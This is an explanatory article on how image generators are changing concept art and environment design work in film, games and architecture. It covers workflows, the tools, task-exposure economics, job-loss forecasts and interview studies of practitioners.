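# How generative AI is changing the work of concept artists and environment designers in film, games and architecture

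## What concept artists and environment designers do, and what image generators can do

Concept artists draw and paint to work out how a character, place or object should look before anyone builds or films it. Film, television, animation and games all depend on their work. Environment designers are artists who design the places, including streets, interiors, landscapes and sometimes whole cities. Architectural visualisers do closely related work, producing pictures of buildings that do not yet exist. Since 2022, image generators have been in use in all of these fields. They are AI systems that make or edit pictures from text, sketches or other pictures.

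Ansaldi (2020), in *Concept Art for the Entertainment Industry*, tentatively traces the term "concept art" to Disney in the 1930s. It became a separate profession from the late 1970s onward, with films such as *Star Wars* and *Blade Runner*. Ansaldi also distinguishes concept art from illustration. An illustration is the finished product, whereas a concept drawing guides the people who will make the product and can stay rough as long as they understand it.

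### A harbour town, from brief to working drawings

A concept artist or environment designer starts from a brief, the instructions given by an art director or client. *AIdeation* (Wang, Lu and Ponsa Campanyà, 2025), which draws on interviews with 12 professional environment designers, describes a typical brief as a project description, details of the key scenes and a few references (existing pictures that inform the design). In an invented example, the brief for a ruined harbour town in an adventure game might run to half a page. It might say that a storm flooded the port forty years ago, that smugglers live on the upper floors, and that the player lands by boat at dusk and must reach the lighthouse on foot.

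The next stage is early ideation, when the designer explores many rough directions before the team commits to one. The designer reads about harbours and collects more references. Some suggest the look of the whole place, and Wang and colleagues found that designers call these "hero" references. Others show details of construction and materials, such as how a slipway meets a quay or what salt water does to brick. A third group covers light, palette or camera angle. Unusual subjects take longer to research than familiar ones. A designer in the study who had to draw a Mayan market, four-fifths of it historical, found only fragments online.

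Then the designer sketches thumbnails, small drawings that show the main masses and the pattern of light and dark. An art director at the visual effects company Industrial Light & Magic (ILM) told Creative Bloq that a page of 20 silhouettes might go to the director, production designer and producers (*ILM art director shares his concept art tips*). The designers Wang and colleagues interviewed often had to give their art directors three to five variations per environment, and most had half a day to a day to explore ideas. One spent a full day sketching a single building for a Chinese steampunk world.

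For the harbour, three directions might remain: a town that has slid into the sea in terraces, one that its survivors have rebuilt on stilts above the wreckage, and one that the sea has receded from, leaving ships in the streets. The art director can reject two of the sketches at little expense, because reworking a drawing costs far less than redoing a 3D model, as O'Reilly's *Game Art Complete* points out.

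Suppose the art director picks the stilts. The designer now paints a larger view of the quay at dusk, with a few human figures for scale. Meanwhile a level designer, who plans the player's route, has built a block-out of the town from plain 3D boxes to test whether the walk to the lighthouse is fun. *Our first-ever e-book for level designers is here* (Zachariah, 2023), an excerpt from a guide by the game-engine maker Unity, recommends labelling each box with its purpose and measurements. A concept artist can then paint on top of a screenshot of the boxes to show style and mood, which is called a paintover. The guide advises against making detailed 3D assets until the team has approved the design. In *How to Make Environment Concept Art and Level Design in One Sprint*, an artist on the horror game *Amnesia: Rebirth* says a line drawing of this kind takes 30 minutes to an hour, with photographs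 clarifying whatever the lines leave ambiguous.

A view of the harbour town at dusk leaves most of its design undecided. It doesn't settle how far the drop is from the walkway to the water, whether the player can survive it, whether the stilts or the old walls carry the houses, whether the decking is ship's timber or new pine, or which doors open. The designer has to decide scale, construction, materials and use as well as mood, because other people will build from the drawings. So the designer adds sheets of details, such as a stair with its width marked, a section through a walkway and a close view of tarred rope. The 3D team looks for parts that it can make once and reuse. Unity's *Creating a prototype blockout from concept art* teaches this approach as modular design. Six wall sections and two kinds of roof might be enough to build most of the harbour.

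If the harbour were a film set, draughtspeople would turn the chosen design into plans, elevations and sections for carpenters. Changes become expensive once the construction coordinator has the blueprints, according to O'Reilly's *The Physical Scenery Process*. O'Reilly's *Art Direction for Film and Video* treats building straight from sketches as an emergency measure. Pictures and building instructions have not always been so separate. A 1923 drawing of the dragon for *Die Nibelungen*, reproduced in The Designer's Assistant's *The Art Of Technical Drawings*, shows the creature's appearance, dimensions and construction materials on one sheet.

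Builders may also take a concept artist's model more literally than the artist expects. Jason Horley, supervising art director at ILM's London studio, modelled Egyptian statues for the television series *Moon Knight* and left some errors in the sculpting because they were half hidden. Horley told Creative Bloq in *From Star Wars to Superman* that the set builders reproduced the errors.

### Who does the work and who approves it

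In film, the production designer heads the art department and answers to the director for the production's overall look. The British Film Designers Guild describes art directors as the department's project managers, responsible for budgets and schedules. Concept artists design particular elements, which then go to the head of department, the producer and the director. Draughtspeople often supply hundreds of technical drawings, and a construction manager oversees the building of the sets. According to a skills checklist from ScreenSkills, the British training body for the screen industries, the production designer must also check that a design is technically feasible and that the set, props, construction and visual effects teams all understand it the same way. This includes deciding where the physical set stops. Carpenters might build the harbour's quay and two house fronts, while the visual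 effects company supplies the drowned town behind them.

Some of the same titles mean different things in games. The art director sets and approves the visual style, and concept artists report to the art director and work from a producer's brief, as ScreenSkills describes in *Concept artist (Games)*. Their sketches also go to programmers and publishers. An "environment artist" in games is usually the person who builds the place in 3D after the concept artist has designed it. In animation, a creative director oversees the design stage, though independent animators often do everything themselves, as Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *AnimAgents*.

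Employment terms vary more than job titles. Concept artists in visual effects typically freelance, according to ScreenSkills' *Concept artist (VFX)*, but ILM keeps an art department across its studios, whose artists may spend only a couple of weeks on a project before moving on. In games, Beffio's *Lead Concept Artist* (2026), advertised in late 2026, is a full-time remote post for someone who reviews other artists' concepts and makes sure that designs suit production and remain readable in play. Keywords Studios' *Senior Environment Concept Artist* (2026), advertised in the same period, offers full-time hours on a freelance or fixed-term contract. That artist reports to a lead artist, and the duties include producing breakdowns clear enough for a 3D artist to follow.

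Studios also outsource concept work to specialist firms, some of them large. One of the two art directors who checked the interview analysis in *AIdeation* managed 40 concept designers at an outsourcing studio, while the other managed 15 at an animation studio. An outsourced artist may therefore need approval first from a lead at the outsourcing firm and then from the client's art director.

In an architecture practice, a partner or director usually leads the design, a project architect runs the job, and assistants draw and model. Visualisers, either on staff or at an outside firm, make pictures of a design that somebody else controls. Unlike the harbour town's stilts, which only have to look as if they would hold, the structure an architect designs has to hold when it is built. The client approves the concept before the team moves on to technical drawings, and planning authorities and building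 regulations limit what anyone can approve.

### How image generators work

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take a large collection of captioned pictures, add random noise to them in varying amounts, and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps, each guided by a numerical encoding of the user's words. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same words. Some newer systems, including the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT in 2025, instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts text.

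Neither method requires a plan of the town. The network is trained on what harbours look like in pictures, so it can produce a convincing quay without anyone having decided how high the quay is, what supports it or what lies behind the camera. It also produces a polished image immediately, whereas a designer normally makes the decisions before polishing the image. Professionals therefore care a great deal about ways to put those decisions back in.

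Text prompts are the crudest way to control an image generator. They convey a description like "derelict fishing port, dusk, fog" well, but are bad at specifying where a staircase should go. All 12 designers in *AIdeation* had tried image generators, and nine already used them at work. Several complained that they needed a clear idea before they could write a useful prompt, which designers don't have early in ideation. Others found that the results looked much alike.

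Starting from a drawing gives more control over composition. The program adds noise to the designer's sketch instead of starting from noise alone, and the amount of noise determines how much of the sketch survives. A 3D block-out gives even more control, because software can use it to calculate a depth map, an image that records how far each surface is from the camera. A generator that accepts depth maps will keep the harbour walls close to where the level designer put them. ControlNet, a 2023 add-on for the generator Stable Diffusion, made this method widely available.

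With inpainting, a designer marks part of an image and the generator redraws only that part to match its surroundings. The designer can replace one roof and keep the rest of the street. Earlier tools often failed at this. One designer told Wang and colleagues that trying to restyle one building had changed the entire picture.

A studio can also train a generator on its house style by continuing an existing model's training on a small set of the studio's own paintings. This is often done with low-rank adaptation, which produces a small add-on file and leaves the original network unchanged. The harbour would then appear in the game's brushwork and palette, but the structural questions would remain open because the add-on doesn't capture how the studio's buildings stand up.

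### From 2022 to the tools of late 2026

OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, all released in 2022, brought image generators to working artists. Anyone could download and modify Stable Diffusion, so many of the finer controls appeared there first. In 2023 Adobe added inpainting to Photoshop, where many concept artists already painted. Since then, the makers of image generators have put much of their effort into editing.

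By late 2026 most of the controls described above had reached ordinary commercial products. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised better preservation of the subjects in reference photographs and more reliable editing over several turns. The release also let users draw inside the chat window, combine the drawing with a written description, and attach comments to specific parts of an image, according to gen-ai.news in *ChatGPT Sketch turns your bad drawings into detailed AI images* (2026). In August, Midjourney began publicly testing an editing model that accepts plain-language instructions and up to four reference images and supports inpainting, gen-ai.news reported in *Edit Model for V8* (2026). Ideogram advertises custom models, a tool for swapping materials, and edits that leave the rest of the picture untouched.

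With earlier image generators, each edit could slightly change the light, texture or structure, and over a long session these changes added up until the image no longer matched what the user wanted. ByteDance built Seedream 5.5, released in November 2026, to stay stable over as many as 100 rounds of editing, according to gen-ai.news in *More Realistic Images More Stable Editing Across 100 Rounds* (2026). These claims come mostly from the tools' makers, but they cover the faults that the designers in *AIdeation* complained of, and complaints from a couple of years ago about uncontrollable edits are a poor guide to the current tools.

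Image generators have also made pictures faster to produce. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November, gives six seconds as the fastest time for a low-quality image and puts total use of the company's image tools at 4 billion pictures a week. For a page of moods, six seconds is an enormous saving over the half hour spent on the line drawing from *Amnesia: Rebirth*. But that drawing follows a tested route through a level and records the artist's decisions about it, so a fair comparison would include the time a designer spends getting the same decisions into the generated picture.

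Generators also keep a scene consistent more easily between edits than between viewpoints. Given the dusk view of the quay as a reference, a generator can paint the same town from the sea, but it has to invent everything the first picture hid, and the width of a street may differ between the two views. Working from a block-out avoids most of these problems, because both views then come from the same geometry.

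Other tools turn still images into video or 3D. Kling AI, which announced its newest image model in *Meet Kling Image 4.0* (2026), also offers image-to-video generation and 4K video, so a designer can turn a still of the harbour into a shot with drifting fog and a moving camera. Other programs generate 3D objects from a single picture, and since late 2025 World Labs has sold one, Marble, that makes whole scenes a user can move through and export. But a game needs more than a scene the player can move through. Epic Games, which makes the Unreal game engine, expects environment artists to consider gameplay and to keep their models light enough for the intended frame rate. If the generated harbour is one continuous surface, someone has to cut it into reusable walls and roofs and make the doors open.

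## Economic models, exposure scores and forecasts of job losses

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An environment designer working on a harbour town, for example, reads about ports, collects references, sketches thumbnails, paints the quay at dusk, works out the stairs and answers questions from the 3D team. An image generator helps a lot with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others, so a prediction about the job has to start with the individual tasks.

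*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) traces this approach to work on computerisation published in 2003 by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks, meaning those a programmer can write down as rules, and complemented them in non-routine thinking and in dealing with other people. Concept art looked safe by this test, since nobody can write down the rules for designing a flooded port. But engineers train image generators on examples instead of writing rules, so the distinction between routine and non-routine work is no longer much use to an artist, though the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks has held up better.

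*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes how automation and new tasks can change the work that makes up a job. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, which can raise demand for the product and for the people who do the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear in which people have the advantage, which is called the reinstatement effect. These effects may not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and sluggish productivity.

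In an art department, displacement would mean an art director generating mood images instead of asking an artist for them. A designer who uses a generator for thumbnails still does the task, but faster. Training a generator on the studio's style and repairing its output are new tasks.

### The time saved on one design

Take a design that used to need 40 hours, 16 of which went on gathering references and sketching options. (These figures are invented, as are those in the table below.) If a generator makes that part four times faster, the 16 hours become 4. The other 24 hours stay as they were, so the design now needs 28 hours, or 0.70 of the old time. In general, if a share p of the work goes s times faster:

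time per design = (1 − p) + p/s

With p = 0.4 and s = 4, this gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.70.

Even if the generator made its part of the work a hundred times faster, the other 24 hours of work would remain, and the design would take less than 4 hours less than with the fourfold speed-up. Extending the tool to more of the job saves more time. At p = 0.6, the same fourfold speed-up reduces the total time to 0.55 of the original. By this arithmetic, a generator that can follow a 3D block-out or change one roof without altering the rest of the street may save a designer more time than one that only paints faster.

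Generated images also create new work, and artists report having to repair errors such as a staircase that leads nowhere. If these repairs take 6 hours (0.15 of the old time), the total rises from 0.70 to 0.85. If they take 12 hours, using generated images saves no time.

The formula's weakest assumption is probably that the remaining 24 hours don't depend on the other 16. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, acknowledge this problem for any task-based study, since some tasks help with later ones. A designer who looks up how a slipway meets a quay to sketch it will use the same knowledge a week later to draw the section. If the generator makes the sketch and the designer skips the reading, the section may take longer.

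### Whether cheaper designs lead to more of them

Saving 30% of the time on each design cuts total hours by 30% only if studios order as many designs as before. The price elasticity of demand, written e here, measures how strongly orders respond to price. At e = 1, a 1% fall in price brings roughly 1% more orders.

Suppose that artists' labour is the only cost of a design and that the whole saving reaches the buyer as a lower price. The price falls to 0.70 of what it was and orders change by a factor of 0.70^(−e). Each order takes 0.70 of the old time, so total hours change by:

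0.70 × 0.70^(−e) = 0.70^(1 − e)

For e = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, that comes to about 0.84, 1.00 and 1.20. The table applies these factors to an art department that used to produce 100 designs a year at 40 hours each.

| Elasticity (e) | Designs ordered, no repairs | Total hours, no repairs | Total hours with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 3,350 | 3,690 |
| 1.0 | 143 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 4,780 | 4,340 |

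Artists work fewer hours when the price elasticity of demand is below 1 and more when it is above 1. Repairs make the loss or gain smaller because they raise the price of each design.

The assumption that buyers receive the whole saving is optimistic. An outsourcing firm might keep half of it as profit, so that the price falls only to 0.85. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, orders then rise by about 28%, but total hours fall by about 11% because each order takes 30% less time. If the firm keeps the whole saving, orders don't rise and hours fall by the full 30%.

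Which elasticity fits concept art? Studios buy it to make something else, so their demand for it derives from the demand for films and games. A textbook formula that goes back to Alfred Marshall and John Hicks covers this situation. In its simplest form:

e = kη + (1 − k)σ

Here k is concept art's share of the production's costs, η is the elasticity of demand for the finished film or game, and σ measures how readily the studio would use more concept art in place of other things it pays for. Concept art is a small part of most budgets. If it were 1%, another invented figure, making it 30% cheaper would save 0.3% of the budget, which is too little to lead a studio to make an extra film. Because k is so small, η has almost no effect on e, which is close to σ.

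Additional concept art could replace some later work. A studio that explored ten versions of a harbour instead of three, for example, might avoid an expensive change to the 3D model. But the game still needs only one harbour, and an art director has limited time to review alternatives. The elasticity for finished designs therefore seems more likely to be below 1, although this is inferred from how studios work rather than measured.

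Demand for images could behave quite differently from demand for finished designs, because directors may well want more images once they are quicker to make. In the example above, suppose the 16 hours of early work used to produce five options, at a little over three hours each. With the generator, an option takes 48 minutes, so a director who now asks for 20 uses up all the time saved, and the design takes 40 hours again. An artist on a day rate is paid for those hours, but one on a fixed fee makes 15 more options for no extra pay. If the director generates the extra images alone, the artist gets no extra hours.

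Some early evidence supports the longer-hours version. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the economist Christos Makridis reports that US arts occupations with higher exposure to AI saw a clearer change in hours than in earnings, and suggests more iteration as one explanation. But those occupations include composers and producers as well as visual artists. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) found that freelancers on a large online platform lost both work and income after image generators were released. This looks more like the low-elasticity case, since a client there may want a single picture, which a generator can supply in full.

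### How researchers score exposure

Economists estimate task exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and abilities involved in each occupation. The US occupational classification has no separate entry for concept artists, so the nearest scores are those for art directors and for special effects artists and animators.

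Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*, measure an occupation's exposure to AI by the abilities it requires. They use crowdsourced ratings to link applications of AI, such as image generation, to 52 human abilities, then use O*NET's weights to link those abilities to about 800 occupations. An occupation scores highly for a given application if it relies on abilities that the raters linked to that application.

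This method usefully separates image generation from chatbots. *Occupational Exposure to AI* (Seamans, 2024), a set of conference slides, ranks interior designers first for exposure to image generation, architects second, art directors 4th, graphic designers 11th, and multimedia artists and animators 18th. Chemical engineers are also on the list at 3rd, astronomers at 5th and air traffic controllers at 15th. Air traffic controllers may rank high because they need a strong sense of space, as environment designers do. The ranking shows which jobs share abilities with image-making, including some that involve making very few images.

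Eloundou and colleagues rate the tasks themselves. Their question is whether access to a language model, or to software built on one, could cut the time for a task by at least half without lowering its quality. They asked human raters and GPT-4 to sort tasks into classes:

- **E0:** no exposure, because the saving falls short of half or quality suffers.
- **E1:** direct exposure, because a chatbot alone can halve the time.
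- **E2:** exposure that would require additional software built on the language model.
- **E3:** exposure that would require a system able to view, caption and create images.

Their main measure gives an E1 task one point and an E2 or E3 task half a point, on the grounds that tools beyond the chatbot take further investment. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' points, with O*NET's core tasks usually counting double.

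In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports scores from a 2024 version of this index. Special effects artists and animators score about 0.54, and art directors about 0.50, the same as producers and directors. Music directors and composers score 0.70, craft artists a little under 0.3, and dancers 0.04.

An art director's score of 0.50 does not mean that AI can do half of the job, since Makridis explicitly says that the index is not an automation rate. The score also depends on counting E2 and E3 tasks at half weight, so occupations with very different mixes of tasks can score the same. For example, an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, six are E2 or E3 and two are E0, would score (2 + 3)/10, or 0.50. Counting the six E2 and E3 tasks in full would raise the score to 0.80, and leaving them out would lower it to 0.20. An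 occupation in which every task needed an image generator would also score 0.50.

Exposure scores for people who make pictures depend mostly on the weight given to E3 tasks. The rubric lists "Creating or editing digital images according to instructions" as an example of E3, so in 2023 a concept artist's central task could score only half a point. ChatGPT has since acquired an image generator, so the original reason for the discount has largely gone. The weighting also matters across the whole economy. Human raters in *GPTs are GPTs* put 3% of US workers in jobs with more than half their tasks exposed when they counted only existing language and code abilities, and up to 49% when they included image tools and other software.

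Mouchel and colleagues tested the effect of this weight. They had seven AI models re-rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks against the abilities of 2026 systems, then recalculated the results with every weight from 0 to 1. They adjusted one version of their index to match observed use of the chatbot Claude. That version gives a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 scores at half weight, but a higher count at zero weight, which gives no credit for additional software or image tools. They conclude that no data can settle the right weight, because it depends on how much credit to give for unrealised savings. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026.

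Records of actual use don't solve the problem, because they can miss visual work. Of the tasks Mouchel and colleagues could match to Claude usage data, only 7.6% showed enough use to register. The Claude data also exclude work that designers do in Midjourney or Photoshop, even if they use those tools all day.

Another difficulty is that Eloundou and colleagues recruited raters who knew language models well and mostly didn't tell them which occupation an activity belonged to. Graphic designers had the second most variable scores of any occupation. The test of equal quality is also hard to apply from outside a trade, because it depends on whether the person who receives the work would notice or care that AI had helped. A rater may imagine a director looking at a picture of a harbour and decide that the director wouldn't notice or care, but a 3D artist who had to build the walkway from that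 picture would notice quickly.

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score could not predict what happens to jobs. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing tools that replace workers from tools that help them. *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations*, a later article on the image-generation rankings, says it is still unknown when tools do one or the other. In the worked example, an exposure score is a rough guide to p. It leaves out repairs and the elasticity of demand, so the same score is compatible with longer hours or with layoffs.

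### The CVL Economics forecast

CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024) forecast that generative AI would affect about 118,500 US jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4% of the industry's 555,000. For games, the figure was 52,400 jobs, or 13.4%. The total across six entertainment industries, including music, broadcasting and publishing, was 203,800, usually rounded to 204,000.

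For these figures, CVL Economics counted a job if AI would affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate the job. CVL notes in its report that the total doesn't necessarily translate into job losses. If a studio merges two posts and keeps both people under new titles, the total still includes those jobs.

The figures come from a survey of 300 executives and managers between 17 November and 22 December 2023. CVL Economics asked them whether they expected AI tools to consolidate or replace job titles in their divisions over the next three years, and what percentage of jobs and which roles this would affect. It converted the answers into a "displacement score" for each industry and for selected occupations, then combined the scores with official employment figures, O*NET data and job advertisements. The report doesn't give the formula for combining them, so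 outsiders can't reproduce the 21.4% figure.

It makes sense to ask managers because they decide which tools to buy and whom to hire, but they were guessing at the effects over three years of a technology that most of their firms had barely begun to use. The samples for single industries were also small. Film, television and animation supplied 120 respondents, and CVL Economics added 30 from broadcasting. The games figure comes from 45 people in games and 15 from streaming services, social networks and similar companies.

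Only 25% of the firms had a generative AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or starting to introduce it. This is hard to reconcile with the 75% of respondents who agreed that generative AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their division. Some may have been thinking of staff using ChatGPT informally, or of small changes to somebody's duties. Respondents seem to have understood "consolidation" broadly, and the forecast for 2026 relies on the same idea.

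In the survey, 39% of respondents in film, television and animation said that AI would affect character and environment design, and 26% said it would affect concept art and visual development. In games, 40% said it would affect concept art. But when CVL Economics asked film and television managers which job titles were at risk, about a third named 3D modellers and only 15% named illustrators or storyboard artists. Managers can evidently expect AI to change how artists draw without expecting to employ fewer of them. CVL Economics lists concept artists among the jobs it considers most affected, but does not estimate how many would lose their jobs.

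The totals leave out freelancers because the payroll data don't cover them. About 29% of workers in arts, design, entertainment and media are self-employed or in similar arrangements, compared with about 7% across all occupations. CVL Economics therefore argues that the true number of affected jobs is likely to be much higher. A studio can also stop hiring a freelance concept artist without eliminating a position.

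Other omissions raise the estimate instead. CVL Economics did not model new occupations that AI might create or any increase in demand for labour, although 94% of its respondents expected new roles or job titles. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, the forecast includes displacement but not the forces that might offset it. It resembles the worked example with the number of designs held fixed.

The Concept Art Association, the Animation Guild, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation commissioned the study. The Animation Guild is a union for animation workers, and the other three represent or support artists, so all four had reason to want the threat taken seriously. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact “Demands Urgent Attention”* reported that they presented the results as a call for urgent attention. Their involvement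 is a reason to look closely at the method, but not enough to dismiss the answers, because the respondents were managers, whose interests often conflict with those of unions.

CVL Economics expected the disruption to fall mainly on entry-level posts, leaving fewer people with the experience to fill senior ones over the following 10 to 20 years. Job totals for the whole industry can obscure this loss of entry-level work. If the harbour town's lead designer uses a generator to make the thumbnails that a junior used to draw, no junior is hired, even though the lead stays employed.

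The forecast's three years end this month. Comparing employment totals isn't enough to check it, because payroll records don't show why a post disappeared or whether one person now does the work of two. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little sign of falling earnings through 2023 and mixed evidence on employment, but the data stop in 2024, so they leave out the last two of the forecast's three years. A fall in film employment since then could reflect fewer commissions as well as AI, and steady employment could hide much of the consolidation that the managers predicted.

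## Interview studies of daily work in film and games

Since late 2022 several teams have interviewed game developers, concept designers and visual effects artists about how they use image generators, usually 9 to 15 people per study. Researchers need interviews to find out who drew the first thumbnails for a picture and who corrected it afterwards, because this can't be learned from payroll records.

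### Finnish game studios at the end of 2022

The earliest of these interviews took place about three months after Stable Diffusion's public release. *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of about an hour each with 14 people from 12 Finnish game studios, including four artists, three art directors, three interface designers and a chief executive. Their median experience in the industry was 12 years. Half answered notices on social media, and half came through the researchers' own contacts. The researchers welcomed people who had never tried an image generator and offered them a demonstration, but everyone who came forward had already used one.

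Two of the researchers labelled the transcripts passage by passage and grouped more than 300 labels into 12 themes, such as the tools' strengths and weaknesses, people's roles in the creative process and the likely effects on jobs. About a third of the interviewees used a generator daily, a third a few times a week and a third monthly. Most were still trying out the tools, often in their free time, for later use at work. Almost all of them used the images for inspiration or to work out an idea.

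Their accounts of finished art are harder to reconcile. Most complained that generators couldn't produce game-ready images, yet more than half mentioned using them for that purpose. More than half also said they kept generated images out of the final product for legal or ethical reasons. At least eight of the 14 made each of these last two statements, so at least two people must have made both. They may have been thinking of different projects or talking about future use.

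Some interviewees were also conflicted about using AI. One lead artist felt "a mild repulsion" when the second generation of tools arrived, because the tools took work from people who had practised their craft for 20 years. After that, the artist didn't want to make AI art. The same artist described using a generator to find a starting point or a new direction when stuck, but never for a final image.

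The study's title, a quotation, suggests more compulsion than the interviews do. Most interviewees who discussed the matter regarded image generators as optional in 2022, though several expected market forces to make them mandatory. An art director warned that schools unprepared for the change would train people who couldn't find jobs. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), a later study of game reviews, summarises the interviews as game professionals describing their situation as "adapt-or-die", which is stronger than the original findings. Vimpari and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of an opportunistic attitude that had become less common in the industry.

 

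That is stronger than the original findings. Vimpari and colleagues cite the phrase as an example of an opportunistic attitude that had become less common in the industry.

Finland is also an unusual place to study concept art. Half of its game companies had eight or fewer employees in 2020, and most have nobody who does only concept art. One artist said they knew no concept artists in the country, although one of the 14 interviewees was a concept artist. When an art director at such a company generates a picture, it may replace an afternoon of a generalist's work, while in a large studio it could replace part of somebody's main job.

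### How environment designers research and combine ideas

The 12 interviews behind *AIdeation* deal more directly with specialist concept work. Wang and colleagues spoke to environment designers with 3 to 15 years' experience for one to two hours each, and asked them to bring their most recent project, a typical one and the hardest of their careers, which tied their answers to particular jobs. A member of the team who had worked as a concept designer developed the categories for analysing the transcripts. The team was designing a new tool for early ideation, so the questions probably drew out difficulties that software might fix.

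These designers looked up facts on Google, asked ChatGPT about unfamiliar subjects, and collected pictures from Pinterest, Shutterstock and the portfolio site ArtStation. They had little trouble with a brief for a cyberpunk street. But one client wanted an "internet world" to show off a celebrity's popularity, and the designer spent half a day trying search terms without finding anything suitable. Other briefs required mixtures of styles that few artists had painted.

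To combine ideas, designers list elements from their references and try them together in rough sketches. One designer often fills a whole A3 canvas this way. Designers move back and forth between sketching and research, since a new idea may need its own references. For example, a designer who decides that the harbour's survivors built with ship's timber has to find out what a house made from it looks like.

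Of the nine designers who used image generators at work, six mainly used them to picture an idea they already had. Only three used them to explore a subject. In the Finnish interviews, by contrast, almost everyone mentioned inspiration. The Finnish group included art directors and interface designers, who may have been satisfied with a picture that only suggested an idea, whereas an environment designer has to work out what the picture contains.

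Generated images often failed as references because designers couldn't rely on their details. One designer avoided them because wrong content could make the design worse. Another found the details so messy that the images were useful only for mood. A third liked some of the elements but couldn't use them without knowing what they were. With a photograph of a real stilt house, a designer can find out what a joint is called and look for more pictures of it, but an invented joint may have no name and no other pictures. Today's generators draw much cleaner details, which may make it harder to notice a joint that no carpenter could make.

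Designers also reported that generators added things nobody had asked for, and one designer couldn't tell how changes to the prompt affected the result.

### Later studies of games, visual effects and film

*Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) brings together the qualitative research on games. The team screened 320 publications from January 2020 to June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. They used meta-ethnography, which compares the interpretations that researchers have drawn from their own material, and arrived at nine themes. Four of the ten studies took place in teaching or training, two dealt only with ChatGPT, and one analysed 3,091 online posts from independent developers. The team rated four studies high for quality, three medium and three low.

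The ten studies in the synthesis include the Finnish interviews, and two of the people who did that research also worked on the synthesis. Agreement between the interviews and the synthesis is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. None of the ten studies followed people over a long period.

Between January and June 2025, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed 15 visual effects artists with credits on Hollywood blockbusters and analysed 26 news articles for *The Limits of Disruption*. The artists had from one to more than 25 years' experience. Recruitment was difficult because many potential participants feared that their frustration with the industry would colour their answers, so the study may have missed some of the people under most strain. Visual effects artists work mostly on finished shots, where the standards are stricter than for concept art. An earlier pilot by Narayan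 and others found a mixture of optimism and apprehension among nine artists. The team thinks this ambivalence has since grown, but two small groups of different people can't establish a trend.

There is less research on film art departments. *DANGER! AI Art Directors Ahead* (Gaylord, Howard and Rohrer, 2026), an undergraduate honours thesis, covers attitudes, working methods, legal policy and employment in these departments. It is also meant to help art departments counter the idea that they are easy to replace, so it is partly advocacy. Most of the detail about daily practice in film still comes from individual accounts in the trade press.

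### Who makes, selects and repairs the pictures

The clearest change is in who makes the first images. In Finland, people in lead roles generated pictures to pitch ideas to clients or their own teams. Some bypassed their artists because there were too few of them, the artists were busy, or explaining the idea would take too long. One person had started using a generator because no artist was available.

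Filmmaker Magazine's *Artistic Outputs* describes a similar use in film. One interviewee made hundreds of Midjourney images as preliminary storyboards for a project called *Wrongdoer*, to explore its visual style, characters and production design. A designer in the Production Designers Collective's *Conversations about Artificial Intelligence in Filmmaking* had used AI to enlarge images for mood boards and directors' treatments, but had not yet used the latest generators in production.

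AI-generated pictures take work from concept artists only if an artist would otherwise have made them. An art director who generates a picture of a harbour, instead of describing it in words or pinning up photographs, has not taken that work from an artist. But the picture contains choices about shape, colour and viewpoint that a concept artist might have made differently, and somebody senior may already be attached to those choices when the artist joins the project.

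Several Finnish interviewees deliberately generated many variations and kept the best. Most felt their role had changed from making pictures to directing the software that made them. They also thought training in art still mattered, because it helped them ask for a particular technique and notice when the colours were wrong. A contributor to the Production Designers Collective's *Should we use artificial intelligence in production design?* makes the same argument about film, saying that people learn to recognise good design through education and practice.

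Selection in visual effects includes choosing how to build a shot. Narayan and colleagues interviewed an artist, given the pseudonym Casey, who had to decide between layering flat images in depth and building a complete 3D scene. AI tools helped Casey test the reasoning before taking an artist off another task, which meant fewer false starts. Senior artists and supervisors gained most from this. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in games, citing an industry survey in which 47% of upper managers and 29% of lower-level staff used AI tools.

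Junior artists told Narayan and colleagues that they kept hearing AI would soon take over rotoscoping, which means tracing moving elements frame by frame to separate them from the background. Two of them were still doing it by hand. One was also learning AI tools but wasn't convinced that this was worth the personal time.

Interviewees disagreed most sharply about correcting AI-generated images. A narrative designer in the Finnish study imagined receiving a nearly finished cyberpunk character and fixing the jacket, the hair and the extra fingers, and described this role as "the assistant to the AI". A lead interface designer in the same study expected artists to be "super happy" to receive a Midjourney image that they could paint over. The lead interface designer and an art director estimated the AI's share of a finished piece at 80–90%.

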